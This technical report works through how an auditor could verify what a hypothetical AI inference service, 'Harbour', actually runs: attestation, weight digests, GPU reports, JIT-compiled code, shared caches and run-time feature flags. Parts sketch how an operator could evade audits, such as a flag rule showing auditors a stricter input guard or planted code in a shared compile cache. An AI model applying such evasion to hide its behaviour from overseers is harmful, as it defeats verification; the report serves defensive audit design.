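start-up options:                      ├─>  measurement  e52a…
  configuration file  90d4…            │
  system disk         root digest 1c83… ┘
```

When the machine boots, it checks the configuration file on its disk against the digest in the start-up options. It then mounts the weights, checks the GPU, and starts the inference server. Customers' software makes the remaining comparisons before it sends a prompt. It may fetch the evidence through Tinfoil's caching servers, which could withhold evidence but couldn't forge it, because the signatures come from AMD and Sigstore.

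Tinfoil correctly says this makes it impossible to change its code without also changing the expected measurements, but the company can change both. A customer's program that trusts a whole repository will accept a new release from it even if no auditor has seen the code. To hold Tinfoil to one audited release, the customer has to pin that release's digest. Tinfoil offers pinning as a beta feature in its command-line tool and one version of its verifier. Its verifier also requires a record, at most seven days old by default, that a release is still current. This should keep an abandoned release from staying in service for long.

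Tinfoil's documentation states that the log proves which binary GitHub built but doesn't alone prove that the binary matches the published source. As the TanStack attack showed, hostile code in a build can produce a bad file that is correctly logged. Tinfoil's machine image is reproducible, so an auditor can close this gap by rebuilding it. The auditor would still have to check the inference container separately, because rebuilding the machine image doesn't rebuild the containers that the configuration file specifies.

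A regulator who arrives a year later can't get a past hardware report from a machine. However, each Tinfoil machine requests a new web certificate when it starts and includes a digest of its hardware report in the certificate, which then appears in public certificate logs. The regulator could use the logs to count the machines that started and to match a saved report to one of them. But the report can't be recovered from its digest, so somebody must have saved it. Tinfoil also doesn't offer a supported tool for reconstructing the evidence.

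### How the weights enter the chain

The processor measures what it loads at start-up, but the inference server reads the weights from disk later, so Tinfoil gives the weights their own digest. Its modelwrap program packs a fixed revision of a Hugging Face model into a read-only disk volume with a dm-verity root digest. That digest goes in the configuration file, which the start-up options cover.

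The Linux kernel then checks every block against the root digest as the server reads it. If a block has changed, the read fails with an error (Tinfoil, 2026). Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013. For Harbour, this would close the gap that Sigstore's model-validation operator leaves between checking the files and reading them.

The root digest is separate from the developer's OMS signature and the digest list inside it, but an auditor can connect them because modelwrap's output is reproducible, according to Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026). The auditor downloads the model's folder, verifies the developer's OMS signature, runs modelwrap on the folder, and compares the resulting root digest with the one in Harbour's configuration file. Without this check, the chain proves only that Harbour serves the files it packed, not that they match the ones the developer signed.

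The kernel checks the weights only as they are read from disk. If the engine quantizes them while loading, the numbers in GPU memory differ from the ones the kernel checked, so the configuration file has to cover the engine's settings too.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes exploratory work with Tinfoil on serving secret model weights. The design packs the weights in an encrypted container image and adds a key service that releases the key only to a machine whose hardware report passes.

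### What NVIDIA's GPU report covers

A GPU has its own firmware, memory and signing key, which the CPU's measurement does not cover. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the Hopper generation. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host's access to a protected part of GPU memory, and the confidential VM encrypts data before sending it to the GPU.

The GPU also signs a report, which includes a random number supplied by the verifier so that no one can reuse an old report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier can get, including whether that number matches, the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the card's start-up firmware), and whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values.

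According to Intel, NVIDIA holds those reference values, and its own service usually does the comparison. NVIDIA therefore makes the attester, certifies it, supplies the expected values and usually judges the result. The security company CENSUS evaluated confidential GPUs in cloud setups and found that the basic checks worked as expected. It also reported that outsiders can't independently verify some of the firmware and that the signing arrangements concentrate trust in the vendors.

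The GPU report's coverage of the driver is less clear than the list of claims suggests. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes the report as verifying the VBIOS, and Secure Boot as the check on the driver. Secure Boot lets the machine load only signed drivers, but an old driver with a known flaw would presumably still have a valid signature. A developer who reviewed the source code of NVIDIA's attestation software found that the report appears to include driver measurements too, but asked on NVIDIA's forum what they cover, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* For Harbour's driver, a95d04f8, the digest of the whole machine image is the safer evidence.

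| What takes part in the answer | What covers it |
|---|---|
| GPU's identity, firmware and confidential mode | The GPU's signed report |
| Driver | Partly the GPU's report; the kernel module through the machine image |
| Weights | Their root digest in the CPU's measurement, up to the moment the server reads them |
| GPU programs shipped in the container | The container's digest, if the measured configuration includes it |
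| GPU programs compiled on the machine | Neither report |
| Which model answered a given prompt | Neither report |

The GPU programs in the table, which NVIDIA calls kernels, do the arithmetic. The confidential VM sends them and the weights to the GPU, which uses whatever it receives. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that users can switch to confidential mode without changing their software. This also means that a GPU running a different model would produce the same measurements.

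A verifier has to connect the GPU's report to the CPU's. In Tinfoil's design, the confidential VM checks each GPU while booting and stops if the check fails. The customer's software relies on the measured start-up code, which an auditor can read, to have examined the GPU's report, and never examines the report itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes attaching an AI chip without confidential-computing features to the CPU's protected environment, in which case the chip has no report of its own to check.

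### Apple's release log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records the measurements of all PCC software in a public append-only log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a device encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose reported measurements match a release in the log. If Apple ran an unlisted version, customers' devices would not send it requests.

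Apple can't alter a device's software for one customer as easily as Harbour could change its chat page, but Apple still writes that software. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has published the source code of the components that validate the servers' reports and enforce the log on devices.

Researchers can download the logged releases, check the log's consistency and start a release on their own Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. They mostly examine compiled programs, though, because Apple publishes only some of the security-critical source code. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the software, so devices may use a version before outsiders can inspect it. The log makes a bad release discoverable later, as the ledger in the Code Transparency Service does, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a release beforehand.

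Until this year, Apple made the processors, certified their keys, wrote the software and ran the service. In June 2026 it announced that some requests would run in Google Cloud on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that reports for components that could leak customers' data if compromised will rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Someone who stole one vendor's signing key then couldn't forge the whole set of reports.

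Apple also says outsiders must be able to inspect the host's software, although a confidential VM is supposed to make the host irrelevant. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source host system for this purpose. Apple said at the announcement that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview, so some of what it described was still planned.

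### OpenPcc

*OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Apple's original design for making one company both the operator and the root of trust, and presents an open alternative on hardware anyone can buy. Its prototype runs vLLM and Llama-3 8B in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

When the server starts, it generates a key pair. It then collects reports from the CPU and the GPU and sends both to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, which returns one signed token covering both reports. The token also commits to the server's public key. The customer's program checks Intel's signature on the token, the values in the token, and that the public key matches. A gateway between the program and the server passes on encrypted requests and stores recent tokens, but can't read the requests.

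Getting a token takes about two seconds, and checking it takes 1.53 milliseconds. If N requests share one token, the cost per request in milliseconds is

2,032 / N + 1.53

which comes to about 22 for a hundred requests and 3.6 for a thousand. The team compared the whole system with an ordinary vLLM server behind the same kind of gateway, over 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. The median delay before the first word rose by 6.73%, and the worst case, a single very short prompt, rose by 28.9%. Words then arrived 3.78% more slowly at the median. All the virtual machines ran on one host, so the figures leave out the delays of a real network. They also come from a small model on a single GPU.

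The prototype's checks, as described, are weaker than the design. In the security analysis, the client compares measurements of the firmware, kernel and application with published values. But the description of the client's code lists only one CPU measurement, the fixed TDX value, which covers the firmware. If the client compares nothing else, an operator could replace the kernel or vLLM, keep the firmware, and still pass. The client also accepts processors whose security updates are out of date. Harbour's auditor would need to tighten both checks before relying on such a token.

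Using Intel as verifier requires little additional trust, because the customer already trusts Intel's signature on the processor's report. However, the service's signing key is a second target for theft, and anyone who has it could issue tokens for machines that don't exist.

### One report for each pod

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, gives each Kubernetes pod its own confidential VM. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) states that the VM's hardware report covers the guest operating system but not the container images or the pod's settings. A verifier therefore learns only that a trusted Linux system is running. For Harbour, that system could be empty or running the wrong model.

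Their system, dstack-capsule, lets many pods share one Intel TDX virtual machine and gives each its own evidence in two layers.

- One of TDX's registers holds a measurement of the node's setup, including a program called the agent. Once the privileged system components are in place, the node irreversibly switches to a mode that refuses new privileged pods and stops changes to that register.
- When a pod asks for a report, the agent uses the Linux kernel's records to identify the caller. It then computes a digest of the pod's identity and its specification, which lists its images, commands and environment variables, and the processor signs that digest with the registers.

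If each pod had been added to the register instead, the register's value would have changed whenever a pod started, and a verifier would have needed the node's full history to interpret it. The chosen design avoids this, but the verifier must trust the agent to describe the pods correctly. The verifier can at least tell from the register which agent is running.

The team tried to make one pod claim another's identity, and the agent ignored the claim. Producing a report took about 24 milliseconds. Each idle pod added about 2 megabytes of memory to a shared base of 793 megabytes, compared with roughly 2,075 megabytes per pod under Confidential Containers. That saving would matter little for an inference server that fills the machine anyway. Sharing also weakens security, since an attacker who breaks out of one pod is inside the same virtual machine as the others. Four of the six researchers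 work at Phala, which builds on dstack, and the team made the comparison with Confidential Containers itself.

With pod-level evidence, Harbour could easily miss a change of image, because the digest covers the text of the specification. If the text identifies an image by a tag such as "latest", the digest stays the same when the tag moves to another image. According to Phala's own checklist, tags make verification impossible. Harbour should therefore identify the gateway image by its digest, 41c7e09a, in the gateway's specification. The system doesn't yet cover GPUs, so Harbour could use it for its gateway and orchestrator but not its inference server.

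### Trust in the hardware

Whichever design Harbour chose, its customers would have to trust the chip makers' designs and the secrecy of their signing keys. Tinfoil says it assumes nobody can extract the keys from a processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the service provider must guarantee that the key doesn't leak and that the hardware measures correctly. A verifier can't check either condition from a report.

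The cloud provider also supplies some of the software beneath the confidential VM. According to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, Google manages the firmware of its Confidential VMs and signs a statement of the firmware's expected measurement. If Harbour rented one, its auditor would be relying on Google's statement for that part of e52a. Tinfoil avoids this by choosing and pinning the firmware itself.

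Physical access is the more serious problem for an audit. In 2025, academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the memory protection of Intel's and AMD's processors, in some cases extracting signing keys. The chip makers replied that these products are not designed to resist such attacks. A person with an extracted key can sign a report that contains e52a for a machine running any software. The log entry would still be valid, the image would still be reproducible, and the customer's checks would still pass.

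This matters most if Harbour owns its servers, because a dishonest operator can then open them whenever it likes. An auditor can require Harbour to rent machines from a cloud provider with no stake in the audit, so that Harbour can't cheat without the provider's help. The auditor can also record which processors belong to Harbour's fleet and reject reports from any others, which makes a key stolen from an unrelated server useless.

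Apple goes further with its own hardware. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. Ernst & Young examined Apple's statements about its controls over setting up these servers, which appear in *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) and cover the year to April 2026. Apple also sends each request to a small group of servers chosen without knowing who sent it, so an attacker who has broken into one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it. For the machines at Google, Apple keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of the hardware, so a server added without authorization should be noticeable.

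## What about code that is compiled and tuned on the serving machine?

Harbour's inference image, 8f12b4a0, contains vLLM, PyTorch and the CUDA libraries. It lacks much of the machine code that the GPU will run, because that code depends on the model, the type of GPU and settings such as how many requests to process at once. The server compiles the missing code after it starts, which is called just-in-time compilation. Neither the CPU's hardware report nor the GPU's covers this code.

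### The compilers in a serving stack

By default, vLLM uses torch.compile, PyTorch's just-in-time compiler. Govedič, Zou and colleagues explain in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM* that the compiler's front end, TorchDynamo, traces the model's Python code and extracts a graph of the arithmetic operations. The back end, TorchInductor, merges neighbouring operations and generates GPU programs for them, often in the Triton language. For matrix multiplication, it can also choose between Triton and two NVIDIA libraries. According to vLLM's documentation, all compilation finishes before the server accepts its first request, so requests never trigger it.

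Two other compilers are common. XLA compiles models for GPUs and for Google's TPU chips, and JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, uses it to compile its programs. NVIDIA's TensorRT compiles a model in a separate build phase and saves the result as a plan file, which a server can load later.

The GPU driver also compiles code. Other compilers often produce PTX, an intermediate language that isn't tied to one type of GPU. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* explains that the driver translates PTX into machine code when a program loads it. The driver saves the translation and discards it after a driver upgrade, because the new driver may contain a better compiler. Upgrading the host's driver can therefore change the machine code that an unchanged container runs.

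| Compiler | When it runs | What its output depends on | Where the results are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch.compile, in vLLM | At the first start | Model, settings, PyTorch and Triton versions, GPU | `~/.cache/vllm/torch_compile_cache` |
| XLA on GPUs | In JAX, when a program first calls a function | Model, XLA version, GPU, timing tests | Tuning results in a folder that the operator names; off by default |
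| TensorRT | In the build phase, on the target type of GPU | Model, TensorRT version, GPU, timing tests | The plan file |
| GPU driver | When a program loads PTX | Driver version, GPU | `~/.nv/ComputeCache`, up to 1 GiB by default |

### Why identical machines can end up with different code

Some of these compilers use autotuning, timing several versions of a computation on the actual chip and keeping the fastest. A sample record in *XLA Tooling*, from OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, lists a time of 31,744 nanoseconds for one small matrix multiplication and the block sizes the tuner chose.

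Suppose one version takes 31.7 microseconds on average and another takes 31.8, and each timing has random error with a standard deviation of about 0.2 microseconds. The slower version then measures as faster about 36% of the time, so two identical machines select different versions nearly half the time. OpenXLA lists heat, changing clock speeds and the operating system's scheduling as sources of this noise, and a guide to repeatable results in PyTorch's attention code (drisspg, 2025) adds other jobs running on the same GPU.

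The choice of version can affect the model's answers, because different versions add the same numbers in different orders. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when it adds from left to right, since each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Real GPUs keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but they can still change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied.

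A model with 400 tunable operations and five candidates for each has 5⁴⁰⁰ possible results, a number with 280 digits. Most would never occur, because some candidates are clearly slower. But even if only 20 operations had a near tie between two candidates, there would still be 2²⁰ results, or about a million, which is too many for the auditor to list the digest of each one.

An auditor could list all 2,000 individual candidates, but a verifier couldn't tell from the hardware reports which ones a machine had chosen. The auditor also wouldn't have tested most of the combinations.

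How much of this applies to Harbour depends on its engine settings. By default, vLLM compiles one graph for all batch sizes, and Govedič and colleagues say that requesting particular batch sizes may lead to more autotuning. SGLang's documentation describes a torch.compile mode that always autotunes. PyTorch has a test switch that makes the tuner choose at random. When drisspg turned it on, some results of the training computation changed from run to run. Serving doesn't use that part, but Harbour's auditor could turn on the same switch and repeat the audit's tests to see whether the tuner's choices affect the answers.

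### What the signed records cover

Provenance for 8f12b4a0 covers the bytes of the compilers in the image, and the digest of the machine image covers the driver's. Neither covers the compilers' output, caches or tuning results, because none of these existed when GitHub built the image.

Compiling and tuning code on the serving machine is less of a concern if Harbour runs the server in a confidential VM whose measurement covers the compilers, the weights and the settings, and if the caches are empty at start-up. Every GPU program on the machine then comes from an approved compiler working on approved inputs. The exact bytes may vary, but an attacker would need a flaw in the measured software to insert their own code.

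That argument fails if the cache comes from outside the machine, and documentation often recommends such a cache. For deployments that add and remove servers automatically, Govedič and colleagues recommend generating vLLM's cache once and sharing it. SGLang's documentation gives similar advice. RAPIDS's *Advanced Topics*, which covers another NVIDIA library, strongly recommends keeping that library's cache in a persistent location and notes that machines can share it through network or cloud storage. PyTorch's *Compile Time Caching Configuration* describes sharing artifacts across a cluster through a Redis database.

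Such caches can contain finished machine code. According to Ulgen's *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile*, PyTorch checks that a cached file was made with the same versions of PyTorch and Triton and for the same GPU. These checks catch accidental mismatches, but they aren't signatures. Someone with write access to the shared folder could plant a GPU program that changes Harbour's answers, and every digest in the release manifest would still match. The TanStack attackers planted a package in a build cache in much the same way.

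### A compiler bug at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems to infrastructure bugs alone, so the weights hadn't changed. A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A faulty setting on TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third bug, in XLA's compiler for TPUs, had existed for some time before anything exposed it.

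Claude picks each token from a list of probabilities, which Anthropic's code computed as 16-bit numbers. The TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, so the XLA compiler converts some steps to 32 bits unless a developer disables this. Two steps could therefore get different answers for which token was most likely. In a simplified example, one step computes the highest probability as 0.4012, while another rounds it to 0.401. If the second step keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4012, it discards the most likely token.

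In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes went missing, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it replaced the workaround with new code that fixed the precision problem. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. The code used an approximate search to find the most likely tokens quickly, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations the compiled search sometimes returned completely wrong results.

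The fault depended on which operations ran before or after the search and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A small test program that triggered the bug gave correct results on a CPU.

Digests would have helped only a little. A release manifest like Harbour's would have shown that Anthropic's token-picking code was new, but the provenance for that code would have been accurate, and someone reading the code would have had no reason to suspect the compiled version. Pinning the compiler's version would have preserved the bug. Anthropic says its evaluations also missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

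Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5, a small model, and suspected it on two others. It has since switched to an exact search, with what it calls a "minor efficiency impact". This is one bug on one type of chip, so it is weak evidence of how often compilers produce wrong code.

### Compiling in advance

If Harbour compiled its GPU programs before the audit, the auditor could test the finished programs and sign their digests. TensorRT comes closest to this arrangement. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* warns that loading a plan file from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted native code, and that nothing in the format confines that code. NVIDIA recommends building the file on a trusted machine and sending it to the servers over a signed channel that detects changes. A plan file normally also contains the weights, so the model developer's signature no longer matches,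 as with a quantized copy.

An auditor can't easily check a plan file by rebuilding it. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* explains that system noise can affect which version the tuner picks when timings are similar, so two builds typically don't give bit-identical results. In TensorRT 10, two builds could even use different numerical precision, according to NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*. Since version 11.0, the precision has to be set in the model. Developers can also save the tuner's choices in an editable file and reuse them in the next build.

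For vLLM, the nearest equivalent is PyTorch's Mega-Cache, which Ulgen describes as a portable copy of all torch.compile caches. Harbour could run the model once on a trusted machine, save the Mega-Cache, sign it, and have each server check the signature before loading it. The server would presumably compile anything missing from the copy as usual, so the auditor should check that the copy is complete.

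XLA offers less support for compiling in advance. Its standalone tool for compiling a whole model ahead of time, tfcompile, works only for x86-64 CPUs, according to OpenXLA. A separate debugging tool can compile for a GPU on a machine that doesn't have one, but it stops at PTX, which the driver still has to translate into machine code.

Harbour can prevent the driver from translating PTX by shipping machine code for its exact GPU type and setting the variable `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT`. NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables* says that a GPU program without suitable machine code will then fail to load, which is what an auditor would want. However, Harbour then needs new files for each GPU generation. For example, code compiled for NVIDIA's compute capability 8.6 runs on 8.9 but not on 8.0 or 9.0.

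Compiling in advance would have made tests of the signed program apply to the one in production, provided the tests used the same batch sizes. It wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's bug, because the company could have signed the faulty program.

### Pinning the tuning results, or not tuning at all

XLA can save its tuning results to a file and load them on another machine, as OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* describes. Harbour could pin this file by adding the digest to its release manifest. The results work well only on the same type of GPU, and users have to check for themselves that the file suits their version of XLA. Pinning a tuning file is also safer than sharing a compiled cache, because the file holds choices such as block sizes. A tampered file might slow the server down or select a version with a known flaw, but it shouldn't be able to add new code.

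The file has to be complete, because XLA normally tunes any missing operation during compilation. The option `--xla_gpu_require_complete_aot_autotune_results` makes compilation fail instead. Other tools are less strict. AMD's *Offline autotune configs* describes a tool that ignores a missing or mismatched file and falls back to its defaults or a new search. FlashInfer, a library of GPU programs, uses live tuning results from the current process ahead of files the operator has loaded. Harbour would therefore have to switch off live tuning as well as supply the file.

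Switching off autotuning altogether is simpler. With `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0`, XLA takes the default or first valid version of each operation. A stricter option, `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops`, also avoids operations whose results vary when the same code runs twice. OpenXLA warns that the replacements for some operations can be substantially slower, and that compilation stops if an operation has no deterministic version. It gives no percentages, so Harbour would have to measure the slowdown on its own model.

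Harbour could also turn off torch.compile in vLLM with the option `--enforce-eager`, which leaves only the hand-written and vendor-supplied GPU programs. Published figures for how much speed this would lose vary widely. Govedič and colleagues cite average speedups of 1.8 to 2 times from torch.compile on a PyTorch benchmark of more than 80 models. For vLLM's own additions to the compiler, they report gains of up to 7% to 15%, depending on the optimization. vLLM already uses fast hand-written programs for some of the heaviest work, so the benchmark figure probably overstates how much Harbour would slow down.

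### Keeping caches inside the measured boundary

The safest cache is one that Harbour's confidential VM creates in its own protected memory and discards when it shuts down. Setting `VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE` stops vLLM from reusing saved results, and `CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE` does the same for the driver. The measured configuration should include both variables, because otherwise an engineer could remove them without changing the measurement.

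The drawback is a slower start. Govedič and colleagues call start-up time a "huge pain point" for vLLM users who add machines as demand rises. AWS says compiling a large graph on its Trainium chips can take more than several minutes. If that delay is too long for Harbour, it can put the cache on a read-only volume with its own root digest, as Tinfoil does with weights, and the auditor could sign that digest. This works only for caches that the software can use without writing to them. XLA's folder of per-operation tuning results has to be writable, so Harbour would need to load those results from a single file instead.

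Forbidding memory that is both writable and executable helps less with this problem. The rule stops an attacker from writing code into the server's memory and running it there directly, so it is a sensible defence for the CPU side of the stack. But a just-in-time compiler can obey it by writing the code and then switching that memory from writable to executable. The operating system's rule also doesn't cover the GPU's own memory, where the driver loads GPU programs.

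A stricter rule would forbid the server from making any new memory executable unless the code came from a file with an approved digest. That would probably break any part of the stack that generates CPU code at start-up, so Harbour would have to compile those parts in advance.

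## Can settings that change after start-up be covered?

A server's answers can change even if it accepts no new code, because many services receive some settings over the network while they run. A feature flag, for example, is a setting that a program fetches from a service and that changes the program's behaviour without a new build. Provenance doesn't record these values, and a measurement taken at start-up comes too early to include them.

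### How a feature flag works

Suppose Harbour's input guard uses a flag service. When the guard starts, it downloads a set of rules into memory and applies them to each request locally, so no request waits for a network call. When an engineer edits a rule, the service notifies every running copy of the guard, which can adopt the new value within seconds. Google Cloud offers a basic service of this kind, Runtime Configurator, which stores named values and reports changes to them.

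The rules for the guard's threshold might look like this, with the first matching line taking effect:

```
setting: input-guard-threshold

customer is auditor-test     ->  0.60
bucket below 10              ->  0.95
everyone else                ->  0.60
```

A threshold of 0.95 lets more questions through than 0.60. The guard assigns each customer to a bucket by hashing the customer's ID together with the setting's name and keeping the last two digits. A customer whose hash is 48,307 is in bucket 7, which is below the limit of 10, and so gets 0.95. The same customer always lands in the same bucket, so engineers can raise the limit to 25 without returning the first group to 0.60.

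Test teams write rules like the first one for harmless reasons, but a dishonest operator could use one to show the auditor a stricter guard than customers get. Even without that rule, an auditor who tests with a single account has a 90% chance of never encountering the 0.95 threshold, however many questions they send. With 20 accounts, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

### Matching digests, different answers

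Harbour's release manifest lists files for settings that operators often control with flags. But a program may use its file only for starting values, which the flag service then overrides. The values here are invented.

| Manifest line | Audited file | Value from the flag service |
|---|---|---|
| `input-guard/threshold` 9a1be6c3 | Block above 0.60 | 0.95 for a tenth of customers |
| `orchestrator/system-prompt` e4083b91 | The audited instructions | The same, plus a paragraph promoting express delivery |
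| `orchestrator/sampling` 27cad56f | Temperature 0.2, high reasoning effort | Temperature 0.8, medium reasoning effort |
| `gateway/routing-rules` b83d1f52 | Every request goes to the audited model | 5% of requests go to a trial model |
| `output-guard/rules` c80a57e2 | Check every answer | Check one answer in four |

Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. If this setting changes after start-up, an auditor who hashes the files on Harbour's machines will still find all seventeen expected digests, and the confidential VM will still report the measurement that begins e52a. The auditor has to read each program's code to see whether it looks for settings anywhere else after reading its file.

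### Three incidents

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI called the edit unauthorized and said it had circumvented its code review for prompts. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

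xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees can't edit them without review, and monitor answers around the clock. Publishing a prompt doesn't show that the service uses it, however. When Grok later questioned the Holocaust death toll, xAI did not clarify whether the May edit was responsible, The Decoder (2025) reported. A signed record of the prompt behind each answer would at least have shown whether the edited version was in use.

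A configuration file caused an outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The file lists the traits, or features, that a machine-learning model in Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses to estimate whether a program sent a request. A database query regenerates the file every five minutes. A change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file grew past a limit of 200 features, although the model used only about 60, and the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy program crashed when it read the file. Most traffic was back to normal about three hours later.

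At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network recovered and failed again as the files alternated, although the proxy's code did not change.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in 2026 about the company's programming assistant to three changes, two of them to settings. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. On 16 April, it added a length limit to the system prompt, then removed it four days later because broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The other change introduced a bug in the code that managed the conversation history, which made the model lose its earlier reasoning.

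Anthropic says its API and inference layer were unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights were also unaffected. An auditor who checked only the weights and the inference engine would have found nothing wrong. The case is less hidden than Grok's, since Anthropic told users about the lower effort level and shipped the other two fixes in numbered releases of Claude Code. But Claude Code sends the effort level with each request, so even a perfect measurement of the server wouldn't cover it.

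### Ways to bind the settings

Running the service in a confidential VM doesn't solve the problem of settings that change after start-up. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) warns that protected hardware may not be sufficient even with remote attestation, and that each workload needs its own controls. A security review of WhatsApp's protected machines found that injected settings could change which code runs.

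The simplest control is to build the settings into the image and delete the code that contacts the flag service. The measurement then covers every value, but changing one word of the system prompt takes a new build, a new reference value and a restart.

Harbour can skip the build by measuring a separate settings file at each start. *TDX and Guest Images* describes how COCOON, a network for running AI models in confidential VMs, does this. A start-up program copies the configuration into the machine, computes its digest, and adds the digest to one of the registers that Intel's hardware reports. It then derives a storage key from the measurements, so a machine with different settings gets a different key and can't read data saved under the old one. Finally, it adds a marker to the register to show that set-up is complete.

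COCOON's digest leaves out a directory for run-time files, so an auditor has to check what programs read from it. Red Hat's documentation for confidential containers describes initdata, which gives a pod its settings at start-up without a custom image and can include a policy that restricts the pod's behaviour. The auditor should also confirm that the hardware report covers this data, because otherwise the host could supply a looser policy.

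A small program like the input guard restarts quickly, but an inference server restarts slowly because it has to reload its weights. Harbour can therefore change settings faster by keeping the ones that change often out of the inference server.

A signed settings bundle avoids the restart too. The measured program contains the public keys of the accepted signers and applies a bundle only if its signatures are valid and its version number is higher than the last one.

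```
bundle: harbour-settings
version: 42
expires: 2026-10-09
values:
  input-guard/threshold        0.55
  orchestrator/system-prompt   e4083b91
  orchestrator/temperature     0.2
signatures: harbour, auditor
```

The rising version number stops an attacker from replaying last month's bundle with a weaker guard. If Harbour wants to undo version 42, it signs the old values again as version 43. But a program that has just restarted may have no record of the last version it accepted, so an attacker who controls the network could give it version 30. The expiry date limits how old a replayed bundle can be, and stops an attacker from keeping the program on an old version indefinitely by blocking updates.

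A second signature could have helped at xAI, which relied on people to follow its review process. If Grok's server had required a reviewer's signature on every prompt, an employee acting alone would have had to obtain the reviewer's signing key or change the server's code.

The program should also report which bundle it is using. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* describes a similar arrangement in which a measured program applies a policy and the policy's digest is sent with the evidence. Harbour's orchestrator could put the bundle's digest in a fresh hardware report whenever the settings change, and customers' programs could compare that digest with a list from the auditor. If the bundle contains rules that depend on who the customer is, the digest identifies the rules but not the value a particular customer received. The measured program could refuse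 such rules and allow only random rollouts.

Signing protects against forged bundles, but not against bad ones produced by an authorized process. Cloudflare's own system generated the oversized file and would presumably have signed it. A program can catch such mistakes by accepting only values within a fixed range. *EVE Runtime Configuration Properties*, from the documentation for EVE-OS, an operating system for edge devices, lists a type and a default for each run-time setting, with columns for a minimum and a maximum. Harbour's auditor could write a similar list, allowing thresholds from 0.30 to 0.60, temperatures from 0 to 0.3, and only system prompts whose digests they have approved.

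The permitted range for each setting has to reflect what the auditor tested. For example, one EVE-OS setting controls whether outside addresses can reach the device's remote-screen ports. A type check would accept either yes or no, so it restricts nothing. The auditor also can't test every combination of settings. Five settings with three permitted values each give 243 combinations, and a setting's effect can depend on the others. Anthropic found that a length limit in its prompt hurt quality when combined with other prompt changes.

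The program also needs a safe response to a value outside the range. Cloudflare's proxy had a limit, but the outage happened because the proxy crashed when a file exceeded it. Keeping the last good file would have been safer. Cloudflare has since said it will treat the configuration files it generates as cautiously as user input.

| Remedy | To change a value, Harbour must | Grok's edited prompt | Cloudflare's oversized file | Claude Code's length limit |
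|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings in the image | Build, publish a new reference value and restart | Stopped, if nobody can skip the review of a build | Ruled out, along with the five-minute updates | Not stopped |
| Settings measured at each start | Restart | Visible to a verifier | Not stopped | Visible, with a date |
| Signed bundle | Collect the signatures | Stopped, if a second person must sign | Not stopped | Not stopped |
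| Audited range | Send a permitted value | Stopped, if only listed prompts are allowed | Stopped, if the program keeps the last good file | Stopped only if the auditor's tests had caught it |

A signed bundle with audited ranges is the best fit for settings that change every day. Harbour can build the rest into the image.

### Run-time settings in Private Cloud Compute

Apple documents the run-time settings of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in its Security Guide. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured the guide's contents page. One chapter covers properties that Apple can change while a server runs and assets that it distributes from the cloud. Apple uses both to manage the server's behaviour between restarts. One appendix lists a server's configuration parameters, and another covers the background programs and services that accept updated settings at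 run time.

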